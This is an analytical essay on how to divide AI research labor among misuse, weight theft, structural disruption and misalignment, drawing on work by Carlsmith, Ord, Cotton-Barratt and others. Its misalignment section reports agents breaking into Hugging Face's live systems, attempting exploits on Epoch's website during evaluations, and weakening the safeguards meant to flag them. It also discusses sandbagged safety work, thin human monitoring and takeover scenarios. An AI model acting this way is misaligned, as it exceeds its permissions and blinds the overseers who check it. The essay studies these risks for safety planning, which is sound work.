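# Matching AI Research Labor to the Risk Expected First

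## AI research labor and four ways its safe use could end

AI research labor is the research and engineering that AI systems do, including writing code, running experiments, reading the results and choosing what to try next. People did nearly all of this work until very recently, but in 2026 AI systems do a large share of it inside the companies that build them. The same systems can also do protective work, such as finding software flaws before attackers do or checking whether a new model behaves as its developers intended. Ajeya Cotra, who led grantmaking on technical AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy in 2024, said on the podcast of the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all plan to use AI systems more in their safety work as the systems improve.

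Plans that rely on AI research labor work only while AI is good enough to help and people can still control it. Several dangers could cut that period short, and work that protects against one may do little against another. Anyone with limited AI research labor has to choose which danger to prepare for, and the order in which the dangers are likely to arrive seems relevant to that choice.

### How much research AI systems do now

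Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Its September 2026 post, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, proposed three public measurements: how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own), and how a company divides its computing power. Anthropic estimated that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February.

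Anthropic used a scale from the research group Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. AI leads a task when it does most of the work from high-level instructions and a person only supervises. More than 90% of the work was at least collaborative, and none was fully autonomous. According to *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic assembled about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents. Claude then looked into how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the level. Because Claude was assessing its own involvement, the 26% figure for AI-led work should be treated with caution, but generous grading would less easily explain the rise from under 1% in half a year.

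OpenAI instead measures how often an agent finishes the tasks researchers give it. *Research acceleration* (2026), which OpenAI published in November, estimates that in October agents completed, without human help, 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise does not measure improvement in ability alone. Such a change could bias the figures in either direction. If researchers now trust the agents with harder work, for example, the figures understate the improvement. The figures are also averages, and success rates differ widely between types of task.

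None of this shows how much faster the research itself goes. OpenAI's research organization ran 3.1 eight-hour agent workdays for every human workday, but Popular AI (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* that this figure measures running time, not discoveries. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, has better evidence on output. It spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed roughly 15 employees. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, METR found that Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and it tentatively credits AI assistance with around 80% of the speedup.

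The doubling estimate is uncertain, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. The low end of that range would be an ordinary productivity gain. Outsiders cannot resolve the uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

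Researchers value this labor. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median OpenAI researcher was willing to give up 30% of the team's computing power, or 40% of its headcount, to keep the best coding agents. The agents now do more than write code to order. Anthropic tested whether Claude could choose a good next step at difficult points in real research sessions. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that Claude matched the human researcher's judgment 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% by April 2026. Daily research consists largely of such choices, so the results bear on how much of the job AI can take over.

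### What limits the labor

The first constraint is computing power, because agents doing protective work run on chips that could instead train the next model or serve paying customers. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Reuters, 2026) reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering on its main internal platform at any one time in August. Few other organizations could run a tenth as many.

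For researchers outside the AI companies, the same constraint takes the form of money. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000. At the median rate, ten researchers would use $6 million of AI in 250 days. OpenAI does not pay list price for its own models, but a university group or a small nonprofit pays something close to it. The gap between OpenAI and such groups may also be widening. Emberson found in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* that the dollar value of this use was growing at about that rate, though part of the growth may reflect a move to more expensive models.

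Even a rich outsider may lack access to the best systems. Companies use new models internally before releasing them, and they never release some of them. METR's team had unusually good access but still could not work freely with Anthropic's unreleased models. A group that defends hospitals or power grids will usually be limited to the models on sale.

Human checking is the limit that more money relieves least. Cotra described a dilemma in which people can either check everything the AI produces, which slows the work to their own speed, or rely on it unchecked, which may give the AI the power to take over. Anthropic's monitoring flags about 100,000 transcripts of agent work a week for further examination, and a human reviewer examines the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000 of those flagged. Automated monitors handle the rest, so the trustworthiness of the labor depends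 heavily on other AI systems.

### The window

The window is the period when AI can greatly speed up protective research but cannot yet overpower human control. The idea owes most to the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who described a "sweet spot" in AI development in *AI for AI safety* (2025). It has two conditions. The best AI systems must be capable enough to radically improve safety, provided that people can get them to apply those abilities. Disempowering humanity must also not be an option for them, given the restrictions people have placed on them, by which Carlsmith means that any attempt would have at most a trivial chance of success.

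The sweet spot matters because of two feedback loops. In the capability loop, better AI speeds up efforts to make AI more capable. In the safety loop, safe access to AI speeds up efforts to make AI safe, judge how dangerous it is, and hold back when necessary. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to outpace the capability loop or restrain it. If only the capability loop benefits from AI labor, people will probably soon face systems they cannot control. Carlsmith calls the stage beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone". In it, AI systems could take over, and people depend on their choosing not to. Protective work can continue there, but under much worse conditions.

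Cotra's term "crunch time" (2026) overlaps with much of the sweet spot, but it refers to the period when AI is already speeding up AI research and systems too powerful to control may be close behind. A world that stopped advancing AI at the right level could stay in the sweet spot for decades without a crunch. Crunch time could also continue after the sweet spot has ended, when AI systems already have the option of taking over. This report defines the window by Carlsmith's conditions, which planners can use to judge whether AI labor is useful and safe to use, and follows Cotra in treating the time as limited.

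Carlsmith grants that the sweet spot, when AI is very useful for safety but cannot yet overpower people, might never occur because AI could become able to overpower people first. Progress might also be so fast that the sweet spot is too short to matter, or people might fail to get useful safety work out of systems capable of it. Some of this is within human control. Better countermeasures widen the sweet spot, and AI labor can help build them. Slowing down during it would help more than slowing down earlier, because AI could use the extra time. Carlsmith does not press that last point very hard, since a plan to race to the edge of danger and then slow down invites doubt about whether the slowdown would work.

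As of late 2026, the window for using AI research labor safely looks open, though not securely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but added that those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. It also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

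A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that the sweet spot concept draws a single line for how capable AI is and a single line for how much capability people can handle safely, when every company and country has its own. Carlsmith accepted that the model was simple and preferred it that way. But the objection is serious when deciding where to direct the labor, because a careful developer can be well inside its own sweet spot while someone else, with similar models and fewer precautions, ends that period for everyone.

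### Four risks

Misuse means people deliberately using AI to cause large-scale harm, chiefly through cyberattacks or biological weapons. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organizations and had broken into a few of them. Claude carried out most of the operation, with people stepping in for a handful of decisions. That campaign was espionage and did not end the safe use of AI research labor. But an engineered pandemic, or an attack that took down power and communications across a country, could scatter the researchers and cut off the data centers that protective work depends on. Either could also lead frightened governments to shut off access to strong models for everyone, including defenders.

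Safe use could also end less visibly, through weight theft, in which a state, a criminal group or an insider copies a model's weights. Weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, and anyone who has a copy can run it. The best-known loss of control over weights happened without a break-in. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted the weights publicly online. LLaMA was weak by present standards, and the leak did little visible damage. Someone who stole a model that can do a quarter of a leading laboratory's research would gain that research capacity. They could run the model without safeguards or monitoring, using it for attacks or to build something stronger, and the original developer could no longer lengthen the window by slowing down.

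Structural disruption is harm from AI's wider effects on jobs, power and institutions, without any single attacker or misaligned system. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford University, found a 13% relative fall in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the American occupations most exposed to AI. Economists dispute how much of that fall AI caused. A fall in hiring is also far from enough to close the window, and disruption would have to do that through politics. Protective research is useful only if governments and companies can act on it, and institutions overwhelmed by mass unemployment, or captured by whoever controls the most AI, may be unable to. Anthropic has cited a version of this worry as a reason to want the option of a pause, which, The Decoder reported, would let "societal structures and alignment research" catch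 up. This is the vaguest of the four risks, and people might recognize only afterwards that it had closed the window.

Misalignment occurs when an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), a summary on the Korean PyTorch forum, recounts how a group of agents broke into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing their hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an incident report on agents that attempted exploits on Epoch's website in October, during another organization's alignment evaluation. OpenAI also disclosed that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behavior, according to EconoTimes.

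Misalignment threatens both of Carlsmith's conditions. A system with the wrong goals and enough ability could overpower human control. Well before it was capable of that, it could deliberately do poor protective work, and with so little human checking, people might not notice. Anthropic has described rare cases of misalignment compounding as AI builds its successors, "growing more frequent but less understood until we lose control of them."

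Google DeepMind's 2025 paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which has the best-known list of this kind, sorts the dangers of advanced AI into misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. It defines a mistake as harm that the AI did not know it was causing. For example, an agent that runs a power grid might overload a line because it doesn't know the line needs maintenance. The list here leaves out mistakes because DeepMind expects ordinary safety engineering to deal with most of them, and because a single mistake is unlikely to end the safe use of AI research labor.

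DeepMind's scheme has no separate category for weight theft. It treats security as one of the defenses against misuse, which is reasonable if the worry is what a thief will do with a model. For dividing up research labor, though, theft should be separate. It gives others the labor itself, including the labor that was supposed to protect against the other risks, and it removes the monitoring and access limits that restrain misuse of the original. Preventing theft also means securing a few companies' computers and staff, which has little in common with developing vaccines or patching public software. The categories still overlap, since a stolen model may well be misused, so harms are sorted here by the protective work that would have stopped them.

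That work currently gets a small share of the resources. Reuters reported that in a sample week in July, safety received about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research, and 12% of the computing power used for AI-run research. The company called these figures conservative because work that helps safety and capability equally counts as capability work. If a company or government has some AI research labor to give to protection, and good reason to expect one of the four risks before the others, should it put the labor toward that risk?

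## What it means for a risk to bind first, and when it should get the labor

A company or government that expects one risk before the others has good reason to work on that risk first, provided that more labor will arrive later and can deal with the rest. Without that later labor, the order of the risks hardly matters, and the planner should assign labor where it does the most good.

### Four meanings of "the most pressing risk"

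The word "binding" comes from constrained optimization, the mathematics of finding the best result within given limits. A limit binds when the best plan reaches it and loosening it would allow a better plan. A limit's Lagrange multiplier is the improvement that comes from loosening it slightly. A factory with spare floor space but too few machines gains nothing from a bigger building, so its floor space does not bind and has a multiplier of zero.

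*Growth Diagnostics* (Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco, 2005) used the multiplier to advise poor countries on which reforms to make first. Governments can push through only a few reforms at a time, so they should pick the ones with the largest multipliers, which need not be the ones that remove the biggest distortions. For example, a country may tax foreign borrowing very heavily and still gain almost nothing by dropping the tax, because its firms have few projects they want to finance. AI research labor for protection is also scarce, and the size of a risk, like the size of a distortion, is not a reliable guide to what the labor can do about it.

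Someone who calls a risk the most pressing may mean that it will come soonest, that it is the most likely to happen at all, that it would do the most damage, or that an extra unit of work would reduce it most. Only the last meaning resembles the economists' multiplier. Each description can fit a different risk. AI-assisted cyberattacks are already happening, some disruption of the job market is perhaps the most likely harm, and a takeover by misaligned AI might be the worst. The risk that an extra month of AI labor would reduce most could be a fourth.

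A risk binds first if, without more protective work, it would end the window soonest. The earliest risk isn't necessarily the one that binds first. The 2025 espionage campaign and the LLaMA leak both came early, but neither ended the window. A risk that existing defenses already contain doesn't bind either, however soon it is expected. Matching labor to the risk that binds first assumes that this risk also has the highest multiplier today, meaning that extra work on it is the most valuable. That assumption needs an argument, because the definition only covers when a risk would end the window.

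### The matching argument

The closest published version is *The first type of transformative AI?* (2025) from Forethought, a research organization that studies how to prepare for rapid AI progress. It covers AI's large effects on the world, both good and bad. Only people living before the first big change can prepare for it. People living after it can still prepare for later changes, and there will probably be more of them, perhaps with automated labor that can do far more work on the same questions than was done earlier. Early changes are also easier to foresee.

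Applied to the division of AI research labor among dangers, the argument has four premises:

1. One risk will bind before the others, and planners can tell which.
2. Labor spent now can reduce that risk before it arrives.
3. If that risk does its damage, the later protective work will not happen, or will happen under much worse conditions.
4. More labor will be available afterward, and it can handle the later risks in time.

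If all of this is true, labor spent today on a later risk mostly duplicates what cheaper, more capable systems will do anyway, but nothing can substitute for labor on the risk that binds first.

The early risk is favored because labor is expected to be plentiful afterward, and that labor can help with everything except the danger that has already come. An early catastrophe would also prevent later work, but that alone doesn't justify putting the early risk first, since losing to a later catastrophe may be just as final. Whether a loss is permanent is a separate reason for ranking risks.

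Forethought does not conclude that people should always work on the earliest change, because small changes tend to come before big ones and some later changes require early preparation. It also treats the order as changeable, since people can speed up some technologies and slow down others. Labor that only postpones the first danger until better help is available may therefore be worthwhile.

### An invented example

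Suppose the world has to get through two risks, one after the other. Left alone, the earlier risk has a 10% chance of ending the window and the later risk a 30% chance. The chance of surviving both is

Survival = (1 − R1·e^(−x1/k)) · (1 − R2·e^(−x2/k))

where R1 and R2 are the sizes of the earlier and later risk before any work, x1 and x2 are the units of labor spent on each, and k sets how much labor it takes to make a difference. Let k be 10. Then about seven units of labor halve a risk, another seven halve what remains, and so on, with each unit achieving less than the one before. Planners have 10 units to spend before the earlier risk arrives. Whatever arrives after it has passed goes to the later risk.

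| Units of labor arriving after the earlier risk has passed | Survival if the first 10 units go to the earlier risk | Survival if they go to the later risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 67.4% | 80.1% |
| 11 | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| 20 | 92.4% | 88.7% |
| 40 | 95.8% | 89.8% |

If no more labor is coming, the 10 units should go to the larger risk, even though it comes later. If 40 more units are coming, the 10 should go to the earlier risk. The 40 units alone would cut the later risk from 30% to about half a percent, so adding the 10 early units would remove only another third of a percentage point. Spending them on the earlier risk would cut it from 10% to 3.7%.

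The break-even point is about 11 later units, the amount that would by itself reduce the later risk to 10%, the size of the earlier one. This holds for any amount of early labor, because in this formula the gain from a unit depends on how much risk remains. Labor should go to whichever risk will be larger after the later labor is done. Near the break-even point, it is better to divide the early labor, and an even split there gives 88.2%.

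The formula contains no dates. If all 50 units were available from the start, the best plan would put about 20 on the smaller risk and 30 on the larger, for a survival chance of 97.2%, whichever risk came first. Order matters only because labor arrives over time, and labor that arrives after a risk has passed can't be used against it.

The exact shape of the curve does not matter much. Suppose labor had more steeply diminishing effects, so that 40 units cut a risk to a fifth of its size instead of a fiftieth. Matching would still do better with 40 units to come, by 89.3% to 85.5%, and the break-even point would still be about 11 units. It matters more whether protection against the earlier risk can be ready in time. If it can't, the early labor spent on it is wasted. With 40 units to come, this mistake makes almost no difference (89.5% against 89.8%), but with none to come it makes a large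 one (63% against 80.1%).

The formula also compares whole portfolios, meaning divisions of the labor among kinds of protective work, rather than scoring each risk separately. *Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck 2015) shows why separate scoring can go wrong. In its simplest case, each of two catastrophes would halve society's future consumption, and averting either one costs 35% of consumption. Society would pay up to 40% to avert one, so each project passes a cost-benefit test. Yet averting both leaves people worse off than averting only one, because a second sacrifice hurts more when people have already made the first. With three catastrophes, the best choice can be to avert two and leave alone the one that society should avert if it could avert only one.

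This result concerns very large sacrifices, and no one proposes to spend a third of the economy on AI protection. But Martin and Pindyck show that dealing with the worst danger and then moving down the list, as many people naturally would, can give the wrong answer even when every danger is valued correctly.

### Ord and Cotton-Barratt on timing

The question of when to work on which danger predates capable AI. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2014) started from what he called nearsightedness. Distant threats are harder to make out, so someone who works on one now may choose the wrong danger, work on the wrong part of it, or do something others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done at that time had less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

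But Ord also gave four reasons to work early. Correcting a mistaken course helps more the sooner it happens. Training and better organization help in all the years that follow. Some labor produces more labor, as when an hour spent building a movement yields perhaps a hundred hours of other people's work. And some work has what Ord called serial depth, meaning many stages that have to be done in order, like the stories of a skyscraper. He advised building up people, money and influence over the next decade, and leaving most of the research on specific risks until later.

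Ord was writing when surveyed experts gave even odds of human-level AI by 2040, so he was planning how to allocate labor over two or three decades. The first dangers may now be only a year or two away. At that distance, nearsightedness is a reason against working on later risks but hardly a reason against working on the first, which supports matching. In 2014, getting more labor later required recruiting and fundraising early. AI research labor grows because companies buy chips and train better models, whatever protective researchers do, but planners do not automatically get access to it. Securing a lasting claim on some of the computing power is probably today's closest equivalent to Ord's movement building.

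Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, replied that uncertainty about dates is itself a reason to do some direct work early. If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to prepare for it, so each person's work counts for more. He compared safety work aimed at AI arriving within 20 years (S, for soon) with work aimed at AI arriving 20 to 70 years out (L, for later):

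v(S)/v(L) = p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

Here v is the value of one more unit of work, p is the probability of the scenario, n is how relevant work done today will turn out to be, and r is the total work the problem will receive before the deadline. The last ratio is inverted on the assumption that, when nobody knows whether a problem needs ten units of work or ten thousand, each doubling of effort adds about the same to the chance of solving it. The value of one more unit is then inversely proportional to the total.

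Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The medians were 0.22 for the ratio of probabilities, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for total work. Their product is about 3.3, so work on the early scenario was about three times as valuable, although that scenario was less than a quarter as likely. He then tried the opposite extreme, in which today's work attracts future work and total effort grows exponentially. In that case, value depends on how much work each problem has already received, and the median for that ratio was 3. The product is 0.66, which makes work on the later scenario about one and a half times as valuable. He guessed that the truth was between the two extremes.

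These numbers should not carry much weight. Most of the ratios rest on five people's guesses, and in the first model the lowest guesses multiply to about 0.12 and the highest to more than 150. Cotton-Barratt warned that swapping one person's estimates for another's could reverse the conclusion, and that the result depended considerably on the assumption about returns. His two scenarios are also mutually exclusive, because advanced AI can first arrive only once, whereas misuse and misalignment could both happen, one after the other. An appendix extends the formula to any two risks. The paper's lasting contribution is the ratio of total work, which plays the same role as the 40 later units in the invented example.

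*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note that its publisher, Forethought, presents as rough, gives a reason to put less weight on short timelines. Preventing an AI takeover is worth only as much as the future that follows, and the note estimates that this future is worth 30% to 50% more if AI research is fully automated around 2035 than if it is fully automated by the end of 2027. Cutting takeover risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case would therefore do as much good as cutting it by 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 case. In the invented example, the value of reducing the earlier risk also depends on what follows, since each point cut from it adds only 0.7 points to the chance of survival while the later risk is 30%.

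Forethought finds it plausible that researchers who can start now should focus on the early scenarios, and that funders may do better by waiting, partly because they could later hire any number of equally skilled AI workers. This distinction matters for AI research labor because computing time can't be stored, while money can be saved and will probably buy more and better labor next year. A laboratory deciding what its agents should do this week therefore has a stronger reason to match their work to the risk expected first than an endowed foundation, which can hold back some of its budget.

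### What can wait for later AI

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) estimated that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. It argued that once AI research effort matched the human total, it would grow at least 25-fold a year if then-current trends continued, with a tenfold gain in efficiency multiplied by a 2.5-fold gain in chips. At 25-fold a year, the supply of AI research labor would quadruple in about five months.

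In the invented example, 10 early units of labor need only about 11 later ones to make matching worthwhile, so a much slower trend would be enough if the later labor goes to protection. That isn't assured, given how little of Anthropic's computing power for AI-run research went to safety in the sample week in July. People also have to be able to trust that labor. If human checking grows slowly, a 25-fold increase in agents may produce a much smaller increase in reliable protective work.

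MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote mainly to oppose a more extreme form of deferral, the view that people should get alignment right and leave every other problem to an aligned superintelligence. They accept deferral in some cases. Searching for drug candidates by hand makes little sense if AI will soon do it far better, and most preparation for nanotechnology can probably wait too.

In other cases the danger comes before AI can help with it. A group of people might use moderately capable AI to take control of a country or an AI company. A later and wiser system could not fix this, because the same group would control it. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than a takeover by AI itself, since an AI can seize power more easily with the help of willing people who are already powerful. If they are right, planners who think only about misaligned AI have misjudged which risk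 binds first.

Some opportunities to reduce a risk also end before the danger arrives. Countries are setting norms for autonomous weapons now, and those norms may shape how many drones they build later. Rivals may be able to strike a bargain only while neither knows who will win. The United States and China could each prefer a guaranteed 20% of the world's future power and resources to a 20% chance of all of it, and so agree in advance to share. Once one country has superintelligence, that country no longer has a reason to make the agreement.

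Such cases suggest that planners should apply the deferral test to individual tasks rather than whole risks. A danger five years off may involve one job that only today's labor can do, such as drafting terms for that bargain, and a hundred that later systems will do better. Matching labor to the risk expected first is a good rule for those hundred. MacAskill and Moorhouse add a kind of task that helps with every later risk, which is making later AI useful sooner. Their examples include gathering good data for it and removing rules that keep officials from using it. They think getting that help even a few months earlier might be enormously useful when events are moving so fast.

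### Work that has to be done in sequence

Extra agents do not make a vaccine trial run faster or bring an election forward. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that treaties and new institutions can take years to negotiate, that terms of office last years, and that future decision-makers need time to learn. For this kind of protection, the important date is the latest date work can begin, which is the date of the danger minus the lead time.

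Suppose one danger is two years away and the protection against it takes six months to put in place, while another is four years away and its protection takes three and a half years. Work on the nearer danger can wait 18 months, but work on the farther one can wait only six months. A planner who looked only at arrival dates would wrongly start with the nearer danger.

In the survival formula, long lead times reduce the amount of useful later labor. For matching to break even, about 11 of the 40 later units, or a little over a quarter, must be usable against the later risk. If only 10 are usable because some steps must be done in sequence, putting the early labor on the later risk gives a slightly higher chance of survival (86.3% versus 85.7%). Matching can therefore still be the better choice when much of the later labor is wasted, but not when protection against the later risk depends almost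 entirely on an early start.

It is hard to say how common such risks are. Of the items on his list, Ord was least sure of serial depth, and the business examples he knew of involved delays of a couple of years at most. A delay of that length would have been trivial over the decades he was planning for, but it could now be longer than all the time available.

Slow work may also finish too late. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord put the chance of transformative AI within five years at about one in five, so a project that takes five years to pay off keeps about 80% of its value. He guessed that someone whose best option before this discount takes five to ten years would still find it the best about half the time after applying it. If the chance were instead put at 70%, the five-year project would keep only about 30% of its value.

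### Risks that arrive together

The matching argument also assumes an interval between dangers, in which new labor arrives. If two risks arrive at once, there is no such interval, so early labor belongs with the larger risk, as in the top row of the table. Rapid progress makes simultaneous arrival more likely. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a century of technology arriving within a decade, and at that pace dangers that would have come twenty years apart come two years apart. But the amount of labor that arrives between them matters more than the number of months, and if labor grows fast enough, two years could be ample.

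Some risks never pass. As long as capable models are available, there is some chance every year that people will use them to carry out a catastrophic attack. Forethought calls this "state risk" because it lasts as long as the world stays in a particular state. Defending against it takes labor in every period. Early labor is therefore less special, since later labor can help with the same danger, but less of that later labor is left for everything else.

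Dangers can also cause one another. Weight theft makes misuse more likely, so securing a laboratory reduces both risks, and a planner who counts only the reduction in theft will undervalue the work. But reducing one danger can also worsen another. The full formula from Hausmann and colleagues adds each reform's side effects on other distortions to its direct benefit, and these side effects can turn a gain into a loss. In AI, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that merging all advanced development into a single project might relieve the competitive pressure to cut corners on safety, but could also make it easier for a few people to take power. Hausmann and colleagues thought most such side effects too hard to predict, and recommended targeting the constraints whose removal has the largest direct benefits, where side effects are less likely to cancel the gain. That seems sensible for AI risks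 too, except where a side effect is as clear as the effect of theft on misuse.

### Whether there will be a gap

In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety*, the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) objects to a plan in which developers build an expert AI researcher, have it solve alignment, and only then deploy powerful AI. He wants AI to help with safety research and expects it to do a growing share, but he sees no clear interval between AI that can do expert research unaided and powerful agents in wide use. Abilities improve unevenly, many companies and countries develop and deploy AI at once, and people may recognize human-level AI only after it arrives, as they do with recessions. By the time a superhuman safety researcher exists, society will already rely on AI in places where it could do great harm.

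Events since then have mostly supported Barak's view. AI came to lead a quarter of the research at Anthropic while the company was selling its models to the public. The remaining gap is the time when a company uses a new model internally before releasing it, and even then it is already using the model in a high-stakes setting, to help build the model's successor.

Barak's point weakens the matching argument less than it first appears to, because the argument needs only a rising supply of labor, not distinct stages. If more protective labor will be available for the dangers of 2028 than for those of 2027, there is still a reason to spend 2027's labor on 2027's dangers. The point is a more serious problem for the assumption that later labor will arrive in time. When the same systems supply both the labor and the danger, the two grow together, so nobody can count on a quiet period in which to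 catch up.

Barak proposes devoting a fixed and sufficiently high share of computing power to safety at all times, rather than using AI for safety first and for other purposes afterward. This is compatible with matching. A fixed share determines how much protective labor is available in each period, an amount that grows with total computing power, but someone still has to divide that labor among the risks.

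Barak's second objection bears on what early labor should do. He doubts that safety depends on one brilliant idea that a later AI will supply, and expects it to need many layers of defense, some of which people have to build in advance. A great advance in finding software flaws would help little if devices couldn't receive updates securely. People can also be slow to adopt a fix. Researchers knew of weaknesses in MD5, a method for checking that data is unaltered, in 1996, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems were still using it in 2020.

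## Which protective work AI labor speeds up

Extra research protects people only where a shortage of research is holding protection back. A planner may know which risk binds first and still waste agents on it, because the real delay lies in factories or legislatures. Suppose a protective project takes 12 months, four of them for research and eight for manufacturing and approval. Agents that do the research ten times as fast shorten the project to 8.4 months, and infinitely fast agents would shorten it only to eight. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law:

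Overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/m)

Here s is the share of a project's time spent on research, and m is how many times faster the research becomes. With m at 10, the project goes 1.4 times as fast if s is one third and 6.9 times as fast if s is 95%.

Matching can still be the right choice when labor is weak against the earlier risk. In the invented example with a 10% risk followed by a 30% risk, suppose that labor is only a fifth as effective against the earlier one. The break-even point then rises from about 11 later units of labor to about 23. If 40 later units are expected, the early labor should still go to the earlier risk, but it adds only 1.5 percentage points to the chance of survival instead of 6. A planner who could pay for a factory instead of agents should seriously consider doing so.

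To estimate roughly what AI labor can do for a task, it helps to know how quickly someone can check whether the work succeeded, whether it needs physical building or human consent, and how long its lead time is. Quick checks let people accept or reject results without redoing the work, and developers can use the same checks to train better models. Physical building and consent limit how far AI can shorten a project. A task with a long lead time may be the most urgent even if AI barely speeds it up.

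### Work that is quick to check

OpenAI reported that its agents succeeded without human help at an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems from August 1 to October 18, 2026. They succeeded at 25% of tasks that involved writing the code that runs finished models and serves them to users, according to EconoTimes. The 54-point gap is more than twice the improvement OpenAI saw on two-to-four-hour tasks between March and October, so for a planner using agents today, the choice of task can matter more than half a year of progress.

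Ease of checking does not obviously explain the gap, since an engineer can run serving code and see whether it works and how fast it is. The difficulty may be in fitting new code into a large existing system, but the percentages alone are not enough to establish that.

The pace of public discoveries has also changed unevenly across fields. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that the pace had changed in mathematics and in the discovery of software vulnerabilities, but found no clear acceleration in making algorithms more efficient. It followed seven optimization problems, including file compression, the chess program Stockfish and the training of a small language model. Language models had contributed to two of the seven, but neither showed a comparable change in pace. Progress on all seven is easy to measure, so having a clear measure is evidently not enough for AI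 to speed up the work. One possible reason is that people had already made the easier gains over years of work. If so, AI labor may help most where few people have looked, which includes much of the world's software.

Automatic checks can also miss important problems. METR (2025) found formatting and general code quality problems in agents' work, and concluded that the automatic scoring in many benchmarks may overstate how useful agents are in practice. Agents have improved greatly since then, but a security fix that passes every test can still break a hospital's scheduling system.

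Even in mathematics, where checking is unusually reliable, a large volume of results takes work to check and correct. OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on October 6, 2026, with formal versions of many of the proofs. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because a sign error had undermined an argument and the work that depended on it. It revised 14 others the same day and made further fixes later that month. Mathematicians can find a sign error, but nobody has an equally decisive way to check the claim that a model has no hidden goals.

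### Work that needs laboratories or agreement

The best evidence on physical work is about science in general. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) combined 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models and a survey of 637 American and British scientists. The scientists said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and they put most of that time back into research. But nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses, as Gamble noted in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (2026). As analysis and coding became easier, the bottleneck moved to physical experiments and checking results.

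A longer backlog can be useful, since a scientist with more hypotheses can test the most promising ones. The hours saved are also the scientists' own estimates, which can be wrong. Cotra pointed out on the 80,000 Hours podcast that software developers using AI were slower in a randomized trial run by METR. That trial used much older systems. The shift toward physical work is more credible than the exact number of hours saved, because it follows from what the tools do. Hall (2026) also reported in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI was helping less in the laboratory.

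Desk work also takes effort to check. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) studied more than half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing made up over half of the average scientist's use. The scientists followed up on about a third of requests to ask for clarification, checking or changes, and they did so more often when the request called for more expertise. Protective research involves many such requests.

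Robots may eventually ease the shortage of people to do laboratory work. Faster machines help much less with protections that need human consent, such as treaties and laws, because the purpose of seeking consent is to let people decide.

### Safety research against capabilities research

Whether Carlsmith's safety loop can keep up with the capability loop depends partly on which kind of research AI speeds up first. Jan Wehner's *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most kinds of capabilities research, meaning work that makes AI more capable, will become ten times as fast before safety research does.

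Wehner scored five areas of safety research and five of capabilities research from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that AI can speed up more easily:

- how short the tasks are
- how far the work relies on engineering instead of new insight
- how much data exists to train on
- how clear the feedback is
- how far progress depends on labor instead of computing power
- how little a scheming AI, one that secretly works against its developers, would sabotage the work
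- how much companies gain by automating it

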